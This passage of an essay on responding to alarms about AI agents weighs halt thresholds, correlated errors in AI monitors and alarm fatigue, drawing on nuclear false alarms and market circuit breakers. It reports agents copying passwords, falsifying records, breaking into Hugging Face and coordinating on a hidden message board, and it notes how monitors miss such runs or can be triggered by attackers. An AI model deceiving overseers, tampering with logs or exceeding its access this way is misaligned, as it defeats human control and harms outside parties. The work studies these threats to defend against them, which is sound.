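A 42% probability justifies halting the whole service, even under the higher threshold of 5%. Full halts fall from about 100 a day to fewer than two.

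The drawback is that the second monitor clears a dangerous run every five or six days. The company can limit this risk by keeping cleared runs stopped and restarting their tasks from scratch. Resuming a cleared run would save $1,000 of work but add about $700,000 in expected damage. The company should use the second check to decide whether to widen the halt, and leave the first halt in place.

Anthropic found the same trade-off in practice. The fast first stage of its classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks only the flagged actions, reduced that to 0.4% but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which the classifier missed.

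The 42% figure depends heavily on the two monitors making errors independently. Some legitimate work looks suspicious to any monitor, so both may misread it. Suppose the second monitor wrongly flags 20% of the harmless runs that the first has flagged, instead of 1%. It then confirms 20 false alarms a day, and *p* is only 3.5%, too low for a full halt at the 5% threshold.

AI models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information gives

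10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. An operator who builds several monitors on its own best model should therefore expect them to agree too often.

The remedy is to test the second monitor on alarms that the first has raised, because the second monitor's error rate on ordinary runs may be misleadingly low. It also helps if the two monitors use different kinds of evidence, as missile-warning crews do when they compare satellite data with radar. One monitor might read the agent's transcript while the other examines network records that the agent did not write. The false records in some of the July transcripts could have misled every monitor that read them.

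### The price of waiting

A person can often settle what two monitors can't, but a dangerous system may continue to do damage during the investigation. Return to the company's original choice, a full halt on an alarm with a 0.9% chance of being true, and suppose that a responder could investigate for 30 minutes first. The check clears 99% of false alarms and never clears a true one. The needless halts it avoids are worth, on average,

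0.991 × 0.99 × $2 million ≈ $1.96 million

If a dangerous run does *d* dollars of damage a minute, waiting costs 0.0089 × 30 × *d* dollars on average. The check is worth making only if this is less than $1.96 million, so *d* must be below roughly $7 million a minute. At that rate, a dangerous run would do more than half of its $400 million of damage before the check ended. With an alarm this weak, the responder should investigate first in all but the fastest emergencies.

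Once both monitors have raised an alarm and *p* is 42%, the same check saves only about $1.15 million in needless halts, and the expected cost of waiting is 47 times higher. The check is then worth making only if the damage is below about $92,000 a minute. A responder with strong evidence should usually halt the AI and investigate afterwards.

Stopping the single run first reduces the damage that waiting can do, however strong the evidence is, because any further damage can come only from what the agent left behind. Investigators can then concentrate on whether it left anything.

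Damage may also happen all at once. An agent that copies passwords may do no harm for an hour and then put them beyond recovery in a second. The cost of waiting then depends on the chance that this happens within the half hour. If that chance is 10%, waiting costs the company about $360,000 on average, still much less than the needless halts it avoids. If the agent were 42% likely to be rogue, with the same 10% chance, waiting would cost nearly $17 million.

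*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

Fortune reports that under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit, the default at the deadline is to pause the training run or evaluation, so someone who is still unsure doesn't have to argue that the probability is high enough to justify a pause. This rule is sensible when a halt affects one run or test, but it would be much harder to defend for a public service that hospitals depend on.

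A time limit also requires enough staff. At the invented company, checking 100 alarms a day for 30 minutes each would take 50 hours, slightly more than two people could do working around the clock. With the second monitor, fewer than two alarms a day reach a person.

### What the rule leaves out

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson presents the cost-loss rule as a useful introduction to valuing weather forecasts but acknowledges its obvious limitations. Several of these limitations matter for AI.

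The rule weighs every dollar of loss equally, so it understates the harm to a company that would go bankrupt after losing $400 million. That company should halt at a probability lower than 0.5%. The rule also assumes that the halt works. If a kill switch works only half the time, it prevents half the damage on average, so the threshold doubles to 1%.

The harm done by a halt, *C*, may change as halts are repeated. Customers who forgive one interruption may leave after the tenth, which would raise *C*, but staff who have practised a restart may lower it.

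Perhaps the most serious omission is that *C* and *L* can fall on different people. The operator pays for a halt, but outsiders may bear much of the damage, as Hugging Face did in July. If the invented company expected to pay only $100 million of the $400 million, it would calculate a threshold of 2% and leave the service running at 0.9%, which would be a mistake from society's point of view. To avoid this, the operator has to count everyone's losses, or someone else has to set the threshold.

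### When nobody knows the base rate

A critic could object that the whole calculation depends on how often runs are dangerous, which nobody knows. The hypothetical company should halt everything if one run in 100,000 is dangerous, but not if dangerous runs are rarer than about one in 180,000. No operator can tell those two rates apart when it has hardly ever seen a dangerous run.

The rate of dangerous runs is very uncertain. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's figures from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Among tens of millions of runs, no real one set off an alert at the highest severity, and about 1,000 set off moderate ones, many of them deliberate tests by staff. If none of 30 million runs had been seriously dangerous, a standard statistical estimate would put the rate below about one in 10 million, but only for similar work and for misbehaviour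 the monitor could recognise. A few months later, in OpenAI's hacking tests, about 1,200 agents joined the unauthorised message board, out of at least tens of thousands. The rate evidently varies enormously with the model and the task, so an operator should estimate it separately for each kind of work. The agents also influenced one another, so dangerous runs can come in large groups after months with none.

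The critic is right that an unknown base rate can leave the decision about a full halt open, but it hardly affects the decision to stop a single run. If stopping a flagged run costs $1,000, it is worthwhile unless dangerous runs are rarer than about one in 360 million. The operator can therefore take this first step without knowing the base rate, and use the stopped runs to learn more about it.

### When the possible loss is catastrophic

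Some people think the stakes make the calculation pointless. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports warnings from several Anthropic researchers that rogue AI could destroy humanity. If *L* is that large, *C*/*L* is practically zero, and any alarm is enough to justify a halt, however disruptive.

Whether this follows depends on how likely a dangerous run is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose one dangerous run in a million would, if nobody stopped it, cause $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That adds $100 million to the average damage from a dangerous run, and the invented company's threshold falls only from 0.5% to 0.4%. But if one in a thousand would, that adds $100 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.002%, and every alarm does justify halting everything.

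In that second case, however, missed runs are a larger problem for the company than alarms. Its monitor misses one dangerous run every ten days, and no response to alarms can stop a run that raises none. The expected damage from missed runs alone would be about $10 billion a day. If these figures are right, there is a strong argument against running the system at all. The operator's leadership should consider that argument before deployment, since a responder with one ambiguous alarm can't settle it.

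The objection is still partly right. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and money is a poor measure of human extinction. When a halt is easy to reverse and the possible harm is permanent, a responder who can't decide should halt. But repeated full halts are also risky, because people may come to ignore the alarm that matters most.

### When someone provokes the alarm

If an operator halts its AI readily, outsiders can force a shutdown by setting off false alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit false alarms in AI safety filters to block legitimate users' requests. If every alarm led to a full halt, a competitor or extortionist who could trigger the invented company's monitor would cost the company $2 million each time.

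A single alarm should stop only the run that caused it, so that someone who provokes an alarm on purpose gains very little. This is better than raising the threshold for all alarms, which would also protect the company from such people but would let a larger number of dangerous runs continue. A full halt should require a second kind of evidence that outsiders can't easily influence. A sudden burst of alarms from one customer may suggest provocation, but a group of rogue agents could also produce one, so someone should quickly check the source before dismissing it.

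Provoked alarms can also wear out the people who answer them. Axelsson recalls old advice from the security trade that intruders are better off striking during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

### How false alarms wear people down

People tend to ignore an alarm after many false ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital researchers call it alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, and earlier studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no action.

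In laboratory experiments, people responded less often or more slowly when more of the alarms were false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant while an alarm warned of faulty products. The share of true alarms varied from 10% to 90% between groups. With practice, the 10% group responded to only about 16% of alarms, while groups with 70% or more true alarms responded to almost all of them. An earlier study they summarise found that people reacted quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and clearly more slowly at 25%. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that early warnings helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, but the benefit disappeared in an experiment where some of the warnings were false.

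In Manzey's first experiment, ignoring alarms was often the right decision. Students lost as many points for a needless response as for a missed fault, so the threshold was 50%, and a student whose alarms were true 10% of the time did best by ignoring them all. A responder with a threshold of 0.5% would be badly wrong to ignore such alarms. The danger is that people learn from experience how often alarms are false, but not how much a true one matters. If the invented company's staff acted on only 16% of its alarms, the monitor and the staff together would stop about one dangerous run in seven.

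Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject a coding agent's actions. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a real operator would, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

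Hospital staff appear to cope better with frequent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025). Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and 128 more alarms an hour slowed them by one second. They typically took more than two minutes to confirm low-severity alarms. Ranking alarms by severity may have kept responses to urgent ones fast, although staff can confirm an alarm without investigating it.

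An operator could try to keep people responsive to warnings by issuing them only when danger is more probable. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model of this approach, a forecaster's probability estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the chance that people obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. Even if precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for its early warnings of severe weather. But for rare events and people who are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%. Rogue AI fits that description, so raising the threshold would probably help little on its own.

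People may also not notice a small drop in false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt icy roads on the advice of a computer program. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* likewise found that a recommendation alone was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than a stated probability, and that giving both worked well. An alert about an AI agent could therefore show the estimated probability beside the threshold for each available halt, such as "Probability 0.9%, stop this run at 0.00025%, stop the service at 5%". A responder could then see that the probability is high enough to stop the run but not the service, which a red light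 alone would not show.

Letting people check alarms produced the largest improvement in these experiments. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could look up the truth behind an alarm in about eight seconds. They checked almost every alarm even when only 10% were true, and that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Almost nobody ignored alarms any more, even when a check took nearly twice as long, though this depended on how much other work people had. The students also got less of their other work done. A check on an AI agent takes far longer than eight seconds, so the result may not carry over fully, but it is still a good reason for operators to prepare the necessary records and tools before an alarm arrives.

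## Checking an alarm in minutes: nuclear false alarms

Since the early 1960s, military crews have watched around the clock for nuclear missiles, with only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false. Declassified papers and later accounts explain how people found the error in several cases, and a responder judging an alarm about an AI system can use many of the same checks. The crews' reasons for waiting apply less to AI, because most AI halts are easier to undo than a nuclear launch.

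### Launch on warning

A country with a launch-on-warning policy plans to fire back before an attacker's missiles land, because it fears that the first strike would destroy its own missiles or the command posts that control them. Retaliation then depends entirely on sensors. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) points out that with so little time the procedures have to be almost automatic, so a crew may have little or no chance to recognise a false alarm, let alone correct it.

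The time available to check an alarm depends on where the missile is launched. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, American satellites that detected the heat of a launch could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an intercontinental missile, and older radars about 15. A system for detecting launches from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven minutes. The crews, the generals and the president had to share that time.

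At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, as Odom recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his remark that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

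### How an alarm reached the president

Four American command posts examined each alarm together. NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the sensor data. Strategic Air Command in Nebraska controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three kinds of conference call, each with more senior people than the one before.

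| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate the sensor data | 3,850, of which 147 concerned possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and begin protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Respond to an attack | 0 |

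A display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference. One of them was a real launch on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and the early path of one was consistent with a target in the United States. According to a memo in Foreign Relations of the United States, the official collection of diplomatic papers, the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The sensors had worked correctly, and a second sensor would only have confirmed that missiles were in the air, so the officers had to establish where they were going.

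### Test data on a live system, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Staff had been testing the computers with data from a simulated attack, and the data had got into the live warning display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had every feature of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Checking only whether the attack looked plausible would not have exposed the error.

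The crews found the error by checking data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to the other command posts. In a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it appeared, but a missile from a submarine near the coast might have landed by then.

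Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The command post did not have the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

NORAD then banned staff from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. It also moved testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. Investigators could not reproduce exactly how the test data had reached the live screens.

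### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display went blank, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed launches from submarines as well.

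Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. Comparing screens was an especially quick check, since a real attack would have produced the same warning at every command post.

The fault lay in the test messages that NORAD's computers constantly sent to keep communication lines open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's staff could not see what their own system was sending to the other command posts.

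The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the confusion and let everyone know there was no attack. But such a conference set off precautions of its own. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

Engineers then put the computers back into the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Budura (1980), in the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, mentions a smaller version of the same failure on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's backup centre displayed different numbers of missiles.

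NORAD stopped sending test messages that resembled attack warnings. It added a screen that showed outgoing messages and software that compared each one with the original data. Staff kept a secure telephone line open so that a person at one command post could quickly correct a false display at another, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the national security adviser. Strategic Air Command also stopped sending crews to their bombers on every indication of an attack. Under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending them. These changes dealt with known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

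### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The missiles would have taken half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet leadership would have needed part of that time to respond. Petrov decided that the alarm was false.

Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radars, which he considered more reliable, had detected nothing. But radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite can detect the launch. The lack of a radar signal was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm at first, and became stronger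 as time passed.

Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. Because the Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, much of the story depends on what Petrov said years later.

It is also uncertain how much Petrov's decision did to prevent a war. Podvig argues that Soviet planners mainly wanted their system to detect a large attack and did not require it to catch isolated launches. If so, Petrov's superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles.

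### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

In January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but it was about the size of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The small number of missiles had reassured Petrov, but a single rocket was not reassuring here, because Russian planners had considered the possibility that an attacker would first explode one warhead high in the atmosphere to blind their radars.

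The crews resolved the alarm by tracking the rocket, which was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. According to most accounts, this took minutes, although one Russian newspaper later described a half-hour crisis. The crews could have dismissed the alarm immediately if they had known about the launch. On 21 December, the scientists had asked Norway's foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries of a launch planned for between 15 January and 10 February. The Nuclear Museum in the United States reports that the notice never reached the radar crews.

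Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so the incident is better evidence of how a notice can fail to reach the right people than of how close Russia came to a launch.

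The accounts do not identify a particular reform. But when Norway again gave notice of a research launch in January 1999, Russian crews tracked the rocket and confirmed that it was harmless, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*.

### The Hawaii alert, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with an instruction to take shelter and the words "This is not a drill". No sensor had detected a missile. The state's emergency agency was holding an exercise, and the officer who sent the alert said he had mistaken it for a real attack.

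The mistake was easy to discover, since anyone who knew about the exercise could explain the alert, but correcting it took much longer. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so the formal correction came long after a real one would have landed.

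Next TV's *FCC*, a news report on the regulator's preliminary findings, says the delay occurred partly because the state had no plan for correcting a false alert. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) began a review of its cancellation procedures the same day. It later required two people to approve every alert and prepared a correction message in advance.

### What an AI responder can ask in five minutes

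Suppose a monitor reports that a coding agent is copying passwords. The responder has already stopped that one run, which disrupted little work, and has five minutes to decide whether to stop other agents that could have used the passwords.

A good first step is to check whether a record that the agent can't change shows the same thing as the alarm. Satellites and radars made good checks on each other because one detects heat and the other detects a solid object, so the same fault was unlikely to affect both. The equivalent for AI might be the access log of the password store, or network records held by another company. Two dashboards that draw on the same log count as one source, as did the screens fed by NORAD's computers in June 1980. Unlike a missile, which can't tamper with a satellite's readings, an AI system may be able to falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in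 July 2026.

A missing record is informative only if it should exist by now. If the network log updates every 15 minutes, the responder can learn nothing from an empty log three minutes after the alarm, just as Petrov could learn little at first from the lack of a radar signal.

The responder should also ask, "Is anyone running a test that would produce exactly this behaviour?" In 1979, 1995 and 2018, somebody knew of an exercise or a planned launch that explained the alarm, but the people who needed the information did not have it. An operator can keep a current list of tests, with the agents involved, the times and the expected actions. Responders should dismiss an alarm as a test only if the test's written plan covers the specific action. OpenAI's responders traced the alarm of 27 June 2026 to a genuine hacking test, but the agents were also breaking into a service that was supposed to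 contain them.

The next check, whether the pattern makes sense, is the weakest. It helped Petrov, but it would have misled an officer who relied on it in 1979, and it did not rule out an attack in 1995. Nuclear planners had at least studied how an enemy was likely to attack, whereas nobody has a comparable picture of how a rogue AI would act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find clues about a check that the company's scorer did not make, and a responder looking for a sensible motive might have dismissed the idea that they would do this.

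The pattern is more useful as a sign that the monitor has failed. If the monitor suddenly flags hundreds of unrelated agents, or the number of flags jumps randomly just after a software update, the responder should suspect a fault like the one in June 1980. Even then, someone should check a few agents against an independent record, because a widespread attack could also produce many alarms at once.

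In the password example, the responder might spend two minutes on the access log and find that the agent's account read 40 passwords. In the next minute, the responder checks the test list and finds a security exercise, but on a different system. The monitor has flagged only this agent, so there is no sign of a general fault. The responder now has enough evidence to stop the agents that could use those passwords, with almost two minutes left. If the log had been unavailable, the responder would have had to take the default action the operator had chosen beforehand.

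### Luck or good design?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that people should not take much comfort from these episodes. He treats the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", in which small faults combine unpredictably in complex, tightly connected systems. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been tenser. Sagan also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the organisation was at fault.

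Brown drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the first of these incidents, telling Carter that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously and that people could override the computers. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people caught the computer's mistake. They stressed that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Warrior Maven, a defence website, uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

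The optimists are right that crews had several chances to catch each error and did so within minutes. In both 1979 and 1980, direct sensor data contradicted the false display almost immediately. Many steps also separated starting a bomber's engines from ordering it to attack. It is hard to see how the failed chip alone could have led to war.

Sagan's argument is stronger on how the parts of the system affected one another. A routine line check could look like an attack, and a conference called to end an alarm could cause an aircraft to take off. The backup evidence was also less independent than it seemed, because only the satellites and one type of radar fed all four command posts directly, while data from every other sensor passed through NORAD. The organisation learned slowly. It had refused to pay for a separate test computer until an accident showed it was needed, and the repairs after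 November did not prevent a different failure in June. In 1985, GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The lack of a catastrophe can't settle the disagreement. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, counted seven false alarms between 1960 and early 1978. Four more led to threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and none of the eleven ended in a launch. If each alarm had carried the same independent chance of disaster, eleven successes would rule out only a chance above about 24%, at 95% confidence. The true chance was surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from examining the safeguards.

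Because every alarm was false, we also can't tell from these cases how well the crews would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had handled the false data well, could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Likewise, a team of AI operators that has become good at explaining away alarms may explain away a true one, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. Drills should therefore include realistic emergencies among the false alarms, and staff should be judged on how they handle both.

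### The pull of the machine's answer

In the nuclear cases, people rejected the computer's warnings. Experiments suggest that an operator should not rely on people to do this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's reports even when other evidence contradicts them, and to overlook problems the machine has not reported.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it. The students had nothing at stake, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. In a simulator study by Mosier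 and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*, pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

The missile crews had two advantages over those pilots. They could telephone people at other command posts who were looking at different data, and they already thought a surprise attack very unlikely. A lone responder may have neither advantage. If an AI monitor writes a fluent explanation of why an agent is dangerous or harmless, the responder may start looking for evidence that fits it. A reassuring verdict is at least as risky as an alarming one, because a tired person may take it as a reason to stop looking.

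Operators can reduce this risk by showing the responder the independent record before the monitor's verdict. The responder should also write down what each source showed at the time, given how easily the pilots misremembered. When two people are available, each can review a different source and form a view before they compare conclusions.

### When doubt is a reason to act

A president who doubted a warning had strong reasons to wait. A mistaken launch would have started a nuclear war, while after a real attack the United States would still have had missiles on submarines at sea. For an operator who doubts an alarm about an AI, pausing it by mistake is often less dangerous than failing to pause a rogue one, so doubt can be a reason to pause rather than wait.

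Nuclear crews followed a version of this rule, waiting only before steps they could not reverse. They started bomber engines and moved command aircraft before they knew whether the warning was real, because they could reverse those steps and might not have had time to take them later. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent for this reason.

But it can be a mistake to take even a reversible precaution at every alarm. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command decided that it should not normally send crews to their bombers on a single unconfirmed indication of attack. An AI operator has the same reason to confirm an alarm before halting a whole service, and the earlier calculation of costs and probabilities shows how quickly repeated halts can become unsustainable.

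Some halts are hard to reverse. Cutting off an AI system that a hospital relies on may harm patients before anyone can restart it. A halt can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July 2026, it erased the message board that would have revealed how the agents were cooperating. Responders should copy the logs and files before wiping a machine, if they can do so without leaving a dangerous agent running.

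Whether people can undo a decision may depend on how well they have prepared. In principle, Hawaii's agency could have withdrawn its alert at once, but it had no plan for doing so and needed 38 minutes. An operator that has never practised restarting its service doesn't know how reversible a halt would be.

The argument for acting under doubt can also fail if the halt provokes a reaction. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and an official could not promise that they wouldn't. Similarly, a rogue agent might notice its operator shutting down other copies of it, and then hide or work faster. If the operator has good reason to fear this, it may do better to take a minute to find all the copies and then stop them together. The delay makes sense only if the agent can't do irreparable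 damage in that time.

Odom thought the country should stop depending on such fast decisions. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he compared the American war plan to those of 1914, which leaders could not reverse once they had set them in motion. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond "at a time of our choosing" instead of within the few minutes a NORAD warning allowed. An AI operator can similarly gain time by denying agents, before any alarm, the access that would let them do permanent damage within minutes.

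## Halts that trigger by rule: market circuit breakers

Nuclear crews left the serious decisions to people, even when they had only minutes to make them. Stock exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading once prices have fallen by a published amount and restart it after a set time. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, and exchanges in several countries have since learned, sometimes painfully, which designs work.

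### Why exchanges stopped deciding case by case

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Some of the selling came from computer programs that sold more as prices dropped. There was no rule for stopping trading. During the day the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, told reporters that he might discuss a very brief halt with the New York Stock Exchange. His remark gave investors a reason to sell at once, in case they could not later. Hong Kong's exchange did close for the rest of the week, and its main index fell by a third on the day it reopened.

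A published rule removes some of this uncertainty, because investors know in advance when trading will stop and for how long. It also means that no official has to decide in the middle of a panic. *Critical Market Crashes* lists further arguments for such rules: a pause gives brokers time to reach their clients for new instructions or more money, and it makes explicit that a market can absorb only so much one-sided selling. But France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Their circuit breakers did not prevent a crash, though three countries are too few to show that the halts did harm.

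### The US market-wide rule

The current US rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Once a second, software compares the index with the previous day's close.

| Fall since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

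The halts at 7% and 13% can each happen only once a day, so after a halt at 7%, trading resumes and does not halt again unless the fall reaches 13%.

Exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds. They first used fixed numbers of Dow points, which became smaller percentages as the Dow rose. On 27 October 1997 the rule closed the market after a fall of only about 7%. That was the only time the market-wide halt triggered before 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9% within the day, too little to trigger a halt. Most people in the industry thought afterwards that a halt would have been better, according to the US exchange operator IEX (2020), and exchanges later lowered the thresholds.

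Trading halts take effect faster when they are automatic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, reviews the four halts of March 2020. Each time, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now), did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays, even though the staff were already on the call and had nothing to decide.

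### The flash crash and halts for single shares

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large fund's program was selling S&P 500 futures quickly, regardless of price, and buyers were disappearing. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at CME paused futures trading for five seconds. Investigators from the two US market regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

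Five seconds is far too short for people to reconsider anything, but it may have been long enough for trading programs to cancel old orders and place new ones. People also had little to reconsider, because no bad news about the economy had caused the sudden drop. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it.

The pause covered only futures. Individual shares kept falling, and some shares in large companies sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at absurd prices.

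The SEC responded with halts for single shares. Its *Investor Bulletin* describes a trial version from June 2010 and its replacement, limit up-limit down, which the agency approved in 2012. Under this rule, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, as *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) explains.

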